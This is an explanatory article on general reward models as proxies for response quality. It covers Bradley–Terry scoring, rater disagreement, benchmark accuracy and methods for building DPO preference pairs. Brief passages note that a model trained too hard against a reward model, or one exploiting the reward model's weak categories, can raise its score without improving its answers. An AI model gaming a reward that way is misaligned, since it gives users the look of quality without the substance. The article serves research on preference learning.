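# Using general reward models as proxies for response quality in preference data

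## What is a general reward model, and what does its score measure?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that response. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can read two answers and pick the better one. The developers collect many of these choices, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

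A general reward model learns from the pooled choices of many people and has no input for who is asking, so a response gets the same score whoever the user is. Researchers now also use these scores outside RLHF as a proxy for response quality, because this takes less effort than judging each response directly. Whether the proxy works depends on what the scores measure, which depends on how people produce them.

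### One prompt, two answers, ten raters

MultiPref is a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons between chatbot responses. One of its prompts is "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) shows the two responses being compared. One is 356 words long and gives a numbered list of factors, starting with style, and the other says in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference. The raters disagreed about this pair, and the paper attributes the disagreement to length.

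Suppose ten raters compare the two answers, and six choose the long one and four the short one. (The numbers from here on are invented.) Each choice yields a preference pair, which is two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Some datasets record more, such as a rating from 1 to 5 for each response, or a scale on which A can be slightly or much better than B. But Lambert says in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, that almost everyone reduces the data to chosen and rejected before training. The pair then doesn't record how strongly the rater preferred the chosen response, or why.

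### From choices to scores

The usual rule for turning pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which people first used for jobs like ranking sports teams. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. If the long necklace answer scores 1.4 and the short one 1.0, the difference is 0.4, e^−0.4 is about 0.67, and the predicted chance that a rater picks the long answer is 1/1.67, or 60%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%.

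Training uses the same rule to learn scores from known choices. The loss for each pair is −log P(chosen over rejected), and training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss. With a gap of 0.4, the loss is 0.51 for each of the six pairs that favour the long answer and 0.91 for each of the other four, an average of 0.67. Widening the gap to 2 would lower the loss on each of the six to 0.13 but raise it on each of the four to 2.13, increasing the average to 0.93. The average is lowest at a gap of log(6/4), about 0.41, where the rule gives the long answer a 60% chance of being chosen, matching its share of the ten pairs.

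In real training data, ten people seldom compare the same two responses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard built from more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models. Each model's score there is based on thousands of comparisons. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too few to estimate a separate score for it, so the network has to predict the score from features. In the common design that *BiasReducer* (2026) describes, the network turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers h, and the score is a weighted sum of them, r = w·h + b. The score of the long necklace answer is therefore mostly a prediction from what raters liked in other answers to other prompts.

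The raters are not always people, either. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of eight open reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 26 million pairs using only the Bradley–Terry loss. People verified a small part of the data under a strict protocol. Earlier reward models and language models with human-labelled examples in their prompts handled most of it.

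### The zero point is arbitrary for each prompt

Add 100 to the scores of both necklace answers. The difference is still 0.4, the predicted chance is still 60%, and the loss on every pair stays where it was. The same holds for any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves this and concludes that the zero level of a reward model is arbitrary for each prompt. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025), which introduces a reward model, likewise describes the loss as learning a relative ranking without calibrating the absolute scores. A score of 1.4 is therefore not an absolute measure of quality. If an answer about income tax scores 3.0, the training objective gives no reason to think it answers its question better than the long necklace answer answers its own.

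The offsets are large in practice. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On the validation set of HelpSteer2, a dataset of human helpfulness ratings, the share was 0.34 to 0.64 for six open reward models and about zero for the human ratings of the same responses. The models scored responses to some prompts much higher overall than responses to others, while the human ratings showed almost no such difference.

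The offset evidently carries some information about which prompts have good answers, presumably because one set of weights has to score every prompt, though the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't guarantee this. On the older HelpSteer dataset, where human ratings vary somewhat by prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the top-scoring 30% of responses from the whole pool. They then repeated the selection after subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from twelve separate reference responses. The second selection was worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

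Two common techniques avoid the problem, since they need only differences within a prompt. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage, and without a separate reward model. It starts from the objective that RLHF uses, which is to raise the reward but pay a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The measure of that movement is the KL divergence, and a coefficient β sets its price. Zhao shows that if a model π is the best possible solution to this problem, the reward must equal

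r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

where π_ref is the starting model and Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula and Z(x) cancels, just as c(x) did. What remains is a loss on the language model's own probabilities. Each training step makes the chosen response likelier and the rejected one less likely, with the starting model as the baseline. In both techniques, optimising too hard can raise the score without improving the responses.

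### Quality means what the raters tended to prefer

The score summarises the choices in the training data. Reading it as a measure of quality requires further assumptions, which Sun and colleagues spell out. The assumptions are that every response has one true value, that each rater perceives that value with a personal bias, and that the difference between the biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, the four people who chose the short necklace answer misjudged it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the same assumption as treating raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth.

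Zhang and colleagues found that much of the disagreement between raters seems to reflect different preferences, such as how long a response should be, rather than noise. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In a small sample of disagreements that they read by hand, verbosity played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively.

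Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that even if there is no single true value to recover, Bradley–Terry training on pooled data ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure named after a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to another randomly chosen candidate. The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the model can give each response any score, so a real network only approximates the result.

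Adding a third necklace answer, the single word "Gold", shows an odd property of the rule. Six raters rank the answers long, short, one-word. One ranks them short, long, one-word. The last three rank them short, one-word, long, because they strongly dislike long answers.

| Comparison | Raters for the first | Raters for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Long against short | 6 | 4 |
| Long against one-word | 7 | 3 |
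| Short against one-word | 10 | 0 |

The long answer wins an average of 65% of the votes in its two contests and the short answer wins 70%. If all three comparisons are equally common in the data, the best-fitting scores are about 1.82 for the short answer, 1.66 for the long one and 0 for the single word. The short answer now ranks first, although six raters in ten still prefer the long one. Halpern and colleagues say this tendency favours breadth of acceptability. Under Borda, an answer scores higher if few people object to it and lower if it divides them. They also note that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. That replaces Borda with a rule that counts how many contests a response wins, which puts the long answer first again. The score thus depends on which other responses the raters saw and how the developers cleaned the labels, as well as on the response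 itself.

The score also depends on who the raters were. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from well-off families. Most of these customers prefer responses that don't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give responses that mention it lower scores. This is bad for students who need the grant, and the model cannot account for this because income is not among its inputs. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context.

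### General quality, shared taste and personal preference

A single score therefore mixes several things. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the interface they used. Three broader categories are enough to judge a quality proxy.

General quality consists of the traits that make a response better for nearly everyone, such as being correct, relevant and helpful. All ten raters ranked the short necklace answer above the single word, and the obvious explanation is that it is more helpful.

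Shared taste is what most users happen to like even though it makes the response no more correct or useful, such as tidy headings. It affects preference data in the same way as quality does. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) makes this point formally. Bradley–Terry scores can perfectly represent a systematic liking for familiar formats or concise answers, yet that liking differs from raters' considered judgement and can even reverse the ranking that judgement would give. Without further assumptions, choices alone cannot separate the two. Zhao gives the example of length. Raters may prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out important qualifications, and the reward model may learn simply that longer is better. We cannot tell from their votes whether the six raters who chose 356 words on necklaces found the list of factors useful or were impressed by the effort.

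Personal preference is the part of a user's liking that differs from what users on average like. In principle, pooling preferences across users cancels it out. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes one user who wants a formal response and another who wants a casual one. A shared reward function averages the two preferences and gives both responses nearly the same score. A gap near zero can therefore mean either that nobody cares or that people care a lot and are evenly split. Actual reward models often produce larger gaps than this averaging would predict. Zhang and colleagues tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an earlier model from the Skywork developers, on pairs that most raters had called a tie. The model still gave the higher-scoring response a 76% chance of being preferred on average, not far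 below the 84% it gave where the raters agreed on a winner.

A personalised reward model keeps the individual in the formula. Its score depends on the prompt, the response and the user u. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, write it as

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u)

Here e(x, y) is the network's numerical summary of the prompt and response, and V holds a few directions along which responses can differ. The weights w̄ apply to everyone, and δ_u is how far user u's weights differ from them. If every δ_u is zero, the model reduces to a single reward model for the whole population. In the two-answer example, the population term scores the long answer 0.4 higher. If a user's own term shifts that gap by −1.2, the gap becomes −0.8, and the user has a 31% chance of choosing the long answer, compared with the 60% that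 the pooled model predicts.

### Two uses of the score

One use of a quality proxy is to label preference pairs. DPO needs thousands of pairs and human raters are expensive, so researchers sample several responses to a prompt, score them, and mark a high scorer as chosen and a lower one as rejected. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) picks responses at set points in the score distribution, such as the mean and one or two standard deviations either side of it. This controls the reward margin, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The score can also audit existing labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared several public datasets with an independent reward model and found that in four of them, the chosen response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. It treats the rest as potentially misaligned. Some surely are, but such a filter would also flag the choices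 of all four raters who preferred the short necklace answer.

The second use is to hold quality constant to study taste. If a user picks one response over another that is just as good by general standards, the choice should reveal something about the user. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test set for personalised reward models, the chosen response follows a particular user's criteria, the rejected one is designed to avoid them, and both are meant to be competent. Researchers can control for quality more mechanically with a general reward score, either by keeping only pairs whose two scores nearly match or by subtracting the score from a model of the user's choices. They then treat what is left, the residual preference, as personal. Subtraction removes shared taste along with general quality, since the score contains both.

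## How well does the score agree with people's judgements of quality?

Using the score to label pairs or to hold quality constant assumes that the higher-scoring response is usually better. Researchers test this by taking pairs in which a person, a stronger model or an answer key has already identified the better response, and counting how often the reward model scores that response higher. The best open reward models now match ordinary users' choices on nearly 80% of pairs, up from about 67% in 2024, but their errors are unevenly spread and some are large.

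### Measuring agreement

The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%.

Best-of-N accuracy is stricter than pairwise accuracy. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than 3,000 real user prompts, counts a reward model as correct only if it scores the best response above every worse response on a list. The reward model Starling-RM-34B got 77% of the helpfulness pairs right but only 60% of the lists. Errors add up because each list requires several correct comparisons. A model that gets each comparison right 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get three in a row right only 51% of the time.

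A reward model can be good at comparing chatbots but mediocre at labelling pairs of responses. To test how well it compares chatbots, researchers use its scores to rank them and measure the rank correlation with a ranking based on people's votes. Errors on single responses can cancel out in such a ranking. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on votes from Chatbot Arena in which the reward model Athene-RM-70B agreed with the voters on only 67% of pairs. Yet its ranking of 20 chatbots had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with theirs, where 1 means an identical order.

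A reward model that always matched people's choices would score below 100% on each of these measures, because the labels are not always what people would choose. In RMB, GPT-4 produced the labels. Zhou and colleagues asked three people to judge a sample of 200 pairs, and their judgements agreed with GPT-4's on 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs. A reward model that scores 85% on this benchmark therefore agrees with GPT-4 more often than these people did.

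### From RewardBench to Skywork-Reward-V2

RewardBench (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models, but a high score on it is now weak evidence that a reward model is good. It covers chat, safety and reasoning, and the best open models score above 95%. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 brought no consistent gain on newer benchmarks. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. On *RewardEval*, a later benchmark built from new human prompts, models score about 20 points lower on average than on RewardBench.

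Skywork-Reward-V2 did improve on the newer tests. The table compares its main 8-billion-parameter model with two earlier open models. The figures for FsfairX come from *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), and the rest come from Liu and colleagues.

| Benchmark | What it tests | FsfairX (8B) | INF-ORM (70B) | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Chat, safety, reasoning | – | 95.1 | 96.4 |
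| RewardBench v2 | Harder best-of-N choices | 62.9 | 76.5 | 84.1 |
| PPE preference | Votes of Chatbot Arena users | 63.1 | 64.2 | 77.3 |
| PPE correctness | Answers with a known key | 61.1 | 64.4 | 83.4 |
| RMB | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 70.2 | 70.5 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | Substance despite changes in style | 71.7 | 75.4 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench | Hard knowledge, reasoning, maths and code | 56.6 | 70.2 | 80.0 |

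A second version of the 8B model, trained on more data, scores 79.8 on the user votes and 87.2 on correctness. In the September 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model still has the highest average, at 76.9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge, is second at 68.5, although the chatbots in that comparison are from 2024.

The main 8B model does worst on the benchmark of ordinary users' votes, which is the closest to what a quality proxy is supposed to predict. Its ranking differs from the voter's on more than one pair in five. Some of these mismatches surely arise because voters disagree with each other, which no general reward model could fix.

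### Which measurements predict results after training?

The two PPE rows refer to Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark by Frick and colleagues. One part contains 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, with votes from 6,120 people on responses by 20 chatbots. The other contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers in general knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following. Each of these prompts has 32 sampled responses, each labelled correct or incorrect. The incorrect responses contain the chatbots' own mistakes rather than inserted ones, so they resemble what a reward model would have to catch in use.

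Frick and colleagues then tested which scores on the benchmark predict how much people prefer chatbots trained with a reward model. They had nine reward models each score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, they used the top-scoring response as the chosen one and a response of random rank as the rejected one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on each reward model's pairs and put the nine resulting chatbots on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

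The pairs from Athene-RM-70B gave the best chatbot. Its Arena score was 1216, against 1178 for the model before training, so it would win about 55% of votes against that model. Four of the nine reward models produced chatbots that scored slightly below the starting model, at 1172 to 1176. Those differences are within the margin of error, but training on their pairs clearly hadn't helped much.

Pairwise accuracy on the human votes predicted these results best. Spearman correlation, on which reward models score highly, predicted almost nothing. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* suggests using accuracy when the task is to rank individual responses, as in training, and Spearman correlation when it is to rank models. Among the subjects with checkable answers, maths was the best predictor. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results.

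A reward model's score in its weakest categories also predicted the outcome better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues think this is because a chatbot in training can exploit any weak area. This makes sense, but they tested only nine reward models, so the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.80 is roughly 0.3 to 0.96. That correlation was also the highest from the many combinations they tried, and the experiment used a single base model and a single training method. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and later performance in a synthetic setting, and reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

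### When the score and the label disagree

The audit of existing labels in *When Data is the Algorithm* used FsfairX as its reward model and covered five public DPO datasets. The four in which the score backed only 70–80% of the labels were:

- TuluDPO, a general mixture of about 273,000 pairs
- ORPO, a mixture of about 44,000 pairs from several sources
- UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4 ratings of responses to over 60,000 prompts
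- HelpSteer2, which has human ratings of responses to about 10,700 prompts

So the rejected response scored at least as high in 20–30% of the pairs. The fifth dataset, Code-Preference-Pairs, had fewer such cases.

We can't tell from the rate of disagreement alone whether the label or the score is wrong. If labels are right 90% of the time, scores are right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, the label and the score will agree on 70% of pairs, and the label will be right in three-quarters of the disagreements. If the two accuracies were swapped, they would still agree on 70% of pairs, but the score would be right in three-quarters of the disagreements.

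FsfairX agrees with Chatbot Arena voters on only 63% of pairs, which is one reason to doubt the score. The score also isn't fully independent of the labels, since FsfairX's training data included UltraFeedback and TuluDPO contains UltraFeedback pairs too. If anything, this overlap should make the score's agreement with the labels look better than it is. A second reward model, from the Skywork series, gave a similar distribution of reward margins on TuluDPO and ORPO, but two reward models can easily make the same mistakes.

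There are also good reasons to doubt the labels. GPT-4 sometimes gave both responses in an UltraFeedback pair the same rating, so the choice of winner was arbitrary. Reward margins in HelpSteer2 cluster around zero, so many of its pairs are probably close to ties. When the score disagrees with the label on such a pair, it makes little sense to call either one wrong.

The best evidence of real label errors comes from Liu and colleagues, whose curation process discarded 14 million pairs. They took the discarded pairs that their checks suggested were the wrong way round, swapped chosen and rejected, and added them to the training data. The 8B model's average over the seven benchmarks then rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Its accuracy on the Chatbot Arena votes rose by 2.5 points, so the swapped labels were closer to what users want.

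The quality of human labels depends heavily on the effort behind them, so they aren't automatically better than the score. In a smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved a reward model's average score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had a list of what to look for in each pair, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines, language models and code execution. A quick human judgement can easily miss a factual error that a search would catch.

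Removing pairs where the score disagrees with the label helps a little. *When Data is the Algorithm* reports that doing this on HelpSteer3, a newer dataset of human preferences, raised average test results by 0.7 points for a Llama model and 0.4 for a Qwen model. But the tests mostly covered knowledge, reasoning and maths, so they can't show whether the filter also removed pairs that reflect reasonable minority tastes.

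### Length, formatting and other side features

The high agreement on Code-Preference-Pairs may overstate how well reward models detect bugs. The dataset's maker inserted bugs into the rejected programs, while the chosen programs work and contain explanatory comments. A reward model could therefore pick the right program because it scores commented code higher, even if the bug has no effect on the score. On PPE, where the coding errors occurred naturally, reward models from 2024 picked the correct program only 44–74% of the time.

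Length can mislead in the same way. Frick and colleagues included a simple baseline that picks the longer response. It chose the correct answer 48% of the time on general knowledge and 50% on maths, so length was useless there. On coding it was right only 31% of the time. Always picking the shorter program would have scored about 69%, better than all but one of the reward models and chatbot judges they tested on that task.

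RM-Bench measures the effect of style more directly. It compares correct and incorrect answers, and varies how long and heavily formatted each one is. In the easy condition the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the normal condition the styles match, and in the hard condition the incorrect answer is the more elaborate one. Liu and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
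|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

Two of the older models score below 50% in the hard condition, which means that when style and correctness conflict, they rank the better-styled response above the correct one more often than not. The 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model loses only 8.5 points between the normal and hard conditions, but the 0.6B model from the same family loses 23, so choosing a small reward model to save money brings back much of the older models' bias toward style.

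A confident tone could plausibly have a similar effect, since raters may mistake an assured answer for a correct one. RM-Bench varies length and formatting but not how confident the answer sounds, so it doesn't isolate this effect.

Other features are harder to find because nobody has thought to test for them. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to guess which features made one response outscore another. They tested each guess by adding the feature to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the guess was correct, the first score should rise and the second should fall. For FsfairX, GPT-4o's guesses passed both tests 36% of the time, compared with 48% for the best trained explainer. Rewriting a response can change other features too, so some correct guesses may have failed, but plausible explanations for a high score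 are still often wrong.

### Pairs on which two reward models disagree most

An average over ordinary pairs can hide rare but serious errors. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors. They rewrote prompts from six benchmarks to make them less familiar, sampled 1,000, and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. They scored the responses with ten reward models and rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For every two reward models, they picked the ten response pairs on which the two models' reward margins differed most. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which response was better in each of the resulting 450 pairs.

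The reward models ranked very differently than they do on ordinary benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, from 2024, came first and agreed with the judge on 91.6% of its pairs. The 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which leads the open models on seven benchmarks, came last with 24.9%.

The test uses only pairs on which two reward models strongly disagree, so on most of them one model must disagree with people's judgement. The result therefore doesn't mean that the newer model is wrong three times out of four in general. The ten agreement rates average 49.9%, about what we'd expect if the two models nearly always picked opposite responses. The rescaling also weakens the test, because one extreme score shrinks all of a model's other margins and so changes which pairs are selected.

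The 2024 winner also ranked only 14th of 19 in RMB, and the chatbot that Frick and colleagues trained with it was slightly worse after training than before. The competition is therefore a poor way to choose a reward model, though it works well for finding a model's mistakes.

In most of these pairs, at least one reward model confidently picked a response that seems clearly worse. Luo and colleagues had three researchers judge 200 of the pairs, and their majority vote matched Claude's choice 94.5% of the time, far above the 75–78% agreement between people and GPT-4 in RMB.

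Luo and colleagues read some of the failures and found reward models that scored short answers higher where the question needed a fuller one, missed literary quality, or applied the same standard to very different tasks. In one example, the question was what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff, and both answers explained that lemming mass suicide is a myth. A Skywork model scored the shorter answer higher, while Claude picked the longer one, which gave more detail about how a Disney film had staged the scene. This looks more like a difference in taste than an error. The example also shows that length can distort a score in either direction, so correcting a preference for long answers may go too far.

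### Checkable answers and matters of taste

Reward models have improved most at judging correctness, but researchers need them least for that. If a coding task comes with tests, running the tests is better than using a reward model. When there are no tests, a model that reasons through the problem can still do better than a reward model. On JudgeBench, o3-mini with high reasoning effort picked the right answer in 100% of coding pairs and 90% of reasoning pairs, compared with 79% and 76% for the 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model. The Skywork model did slightly better than o3-mini on maths and clearly better on knowledge.

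The choice of reward model matters as much as the subject. *DualEval* (2026) compared a public reward model with a proprietary one on pairs where people had picked a clear winner:

| Domain | Pairs | Public model | Proprietary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57.3% | 73.9% |
| Maths | 120 | 70.8% | 87.5% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 59.6% | 74.2% |

With 195 pairs, the margin of error on the public model's coding result is about 7 points, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Both models did best on maths, where people can often tell that an answer is wrong.

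The score is a better stand-in for basic competence. On RewardBench v2, the 8B Skywork-Reward-V2 model gets 98% on picking responses that stay on topic and 97% on safety. Raters also tend to agree about safety, and Wang and colleagues found that they were unanimous about harmlessness for 87% of the examples in MultiPref. A good reward model should therefore reliably filter out irrelevant or harmful responses. It is much less reliable at checking whether a response follows an exact instruction, where the Skywork model gets 66%.

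Large differences in quality are also easier to judge than small ones. Wang and colleagues built a reward model that gives each response a range of possible scores, and dropped the 30% of pairs on which the ranges were hardest to tell apart. Accuracy on the helpfulness pairs in RMB rose from 81% to 88%.

The score is weakest when both responses are competent and people want different things. In MultiPref, each response was preferred overall by at least one rater in 46% of examples. Raters sometimes disagree even about correctness. Wang and colleagues found that 42% of the HelpSteer2 responses they examined had correctness ratings at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4.

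## How are preference pairs built from reward scores, and which choices work best?

Reward models compare responses more reliably when the responses differ a lot in quality, so developers usually build preference pairs from responses whose scores are far apart. Several experiments found that training on pairs with nearly equal scores improves a chatbot little, but some found that pairs whose rejected response is the worst of a large sample also work poorly. Between those extremes, the size of the score gap seems to matter less than how good the chosen response is and which models wrote the two responses.

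### The standard pipeline

Most developers follow the same four steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the model they want to train.
2. Score every response with a reward model.
3. Mark the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected.
4. Train the model on these pairs with DPO.

Iterative DPO repeats all four steps with the improved model.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to the necklace question, in the order A to H, and a reward model scores them on a scale from 0 to 9. (These scores are invented.)

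| Response | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6.8 | 5.0 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 8.6 | 5.8 |

The max–min rule in step 3 makes G the chosen response and F the rejected one, with a reward margin of 7.8.

Developers often sample about five responses per prompt. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a family of Japanese language models, describes sampling four and scoring them with gpt-oss-120b, an open language model acting as a judge, instead of a reward model. For helpfulness prompts, the developers kept a pair only if the top score was above 6 and the margin was at least 2. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the model wouldn't learn to prefer responses based on their length.

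Sampling a fixed number of responses per prompt wastes computation on prompts where all the responses score about the same. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) stops sampling once the expected improvement in the best score is too small to justify the computation for another response. In a preliminary experiment with seven rounds of iterative DPO on maths problems, this matched the accuracy of always sampling 16 responses while using fewer.

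### Filtering by margin and flipping labels

A margin filter removes pairs whose reward margin falls below some threshold, mainly because the reward model often ranks such pairs wrongly. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) add a theoretical reason. Random label errors shrink a model's learned differences toward zero, and selecting pairs with large margins counteracts this.

The same scores can also correct existing labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between chatbot responses, using a different random order of the same pairs for each model. For each pair, they averaged the ten models' margins (the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score). The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, so the models gave the rejected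 response a higher score on average even though they had been trained on the opposite label.

Many labels on low-margin pairs look wrong. On a separate validation set, GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54% of those with margins near zero, and 16% of the 500 with the lowest. Wang and colleagues then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data, ranked by margin. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two roughly matched it. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths made those pairs useful, though some of the original labels may have correctly recorded a minority taste.

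The tenth of pairs with the highest margins wasn't the best training set either. The loss on those pairs quickly fell to zero while validation loss rose, which the researchers attribute to the model learning surface patterns. Label smoothing helped. It trains the model to be, say, 90% rather than 100% sure that the chosen response is better, so the model gains nothing from pushing the margin ever higher.

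These experiments trained reward models, for which correct labels matter most. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu et al., 2025) also recommends large margins for training them. It proves that pairs with larger and more consistent margins give a more accurate estimate of the reward model's true loss, and reports that the advantage carries over to DPO.

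### Why more samples can make the pairs worse

With the max–min rule, sampling more responses should help, since the best of 200 is usually better than the best of five. *Finding the Sweet Spot* tested this on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and the reward model ArmoRM scored 5 to 200 responses to each. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts statistically for differences in answer length.

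Using more samples didn't reliably improve results. The base Llama model's results fluctuated, the instruction-tuned Llama model and the base Mistral model got worse overall, and the other Mistral model improved slightly before declining. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate of 23.8%, which rose to 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

To find out which pairs work better, the researchers selected seven of the 200 responses to each prompt: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those with scores closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These form 21 possible pairs. The researchers trained each of the four models on each kind of pair, producing 84 chatbots.

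The best results usually came from pairing a chosen response whose reward score was two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected response two standard deviations below it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave 48.18%, compared with 34.63% when the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean. The pattern was similar for that model with 400 samples per prompt. In the table, μ is the mean score and σ is the standard deviation.

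| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 | – |

A response at μ − 2σ works much better as the rejected response than the lowest-scoring one. If scores followed a normal distribution, the lowest of 200 would on average be about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, not much further out than μ − 2σ. Yet moving from the lowest score to μ − 2σ changed the win rate by several points, while moving from μ − 2σ to the mean changed it by only one to four.

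*Finding the Sweet Spot* blames overfitting, and the max–min pairs did reach the lowest training loss. The paper also argues mathematically that the margin between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of samples until the DPO loss is nearly flat. This argument is less convincing because the DPO loss contains the language model's own probabilities, not the reward model's scores, so a large reward margin doesn't flatten it directly.

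A simpler explanation is that the lowest-scoring response is often broken in an unusual way, so rejecting it teaches the model to avoid something it rarely does. Wan and colleagues found that reward scores sometimes include extremely low outliers, which they had to filter out for their stopping rule to work well. Nobody seems to have checked whether such outliers explain the decline.

The practical rule is to choose the best of all n responses and reject the worst of five picked at random. In the invented example, the worst of the first five is B, so the pair is G over B. Rejecting the response closest to μ − 2σ wouldn't help with so few responses. The mean is 6.0 and the standard deviation is 2.2, so the target is about 1.6, and the closest response is again F.

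If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so it only roughly approximates μ − 2σ. The difference hardly matters, because rejecting at μ − σ works almost as well. With this rule, results improved for all four models as n rose from 5 to 200, except for a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. When a Skywork reward model replaced ArmoRM, results improved and then levelled off.

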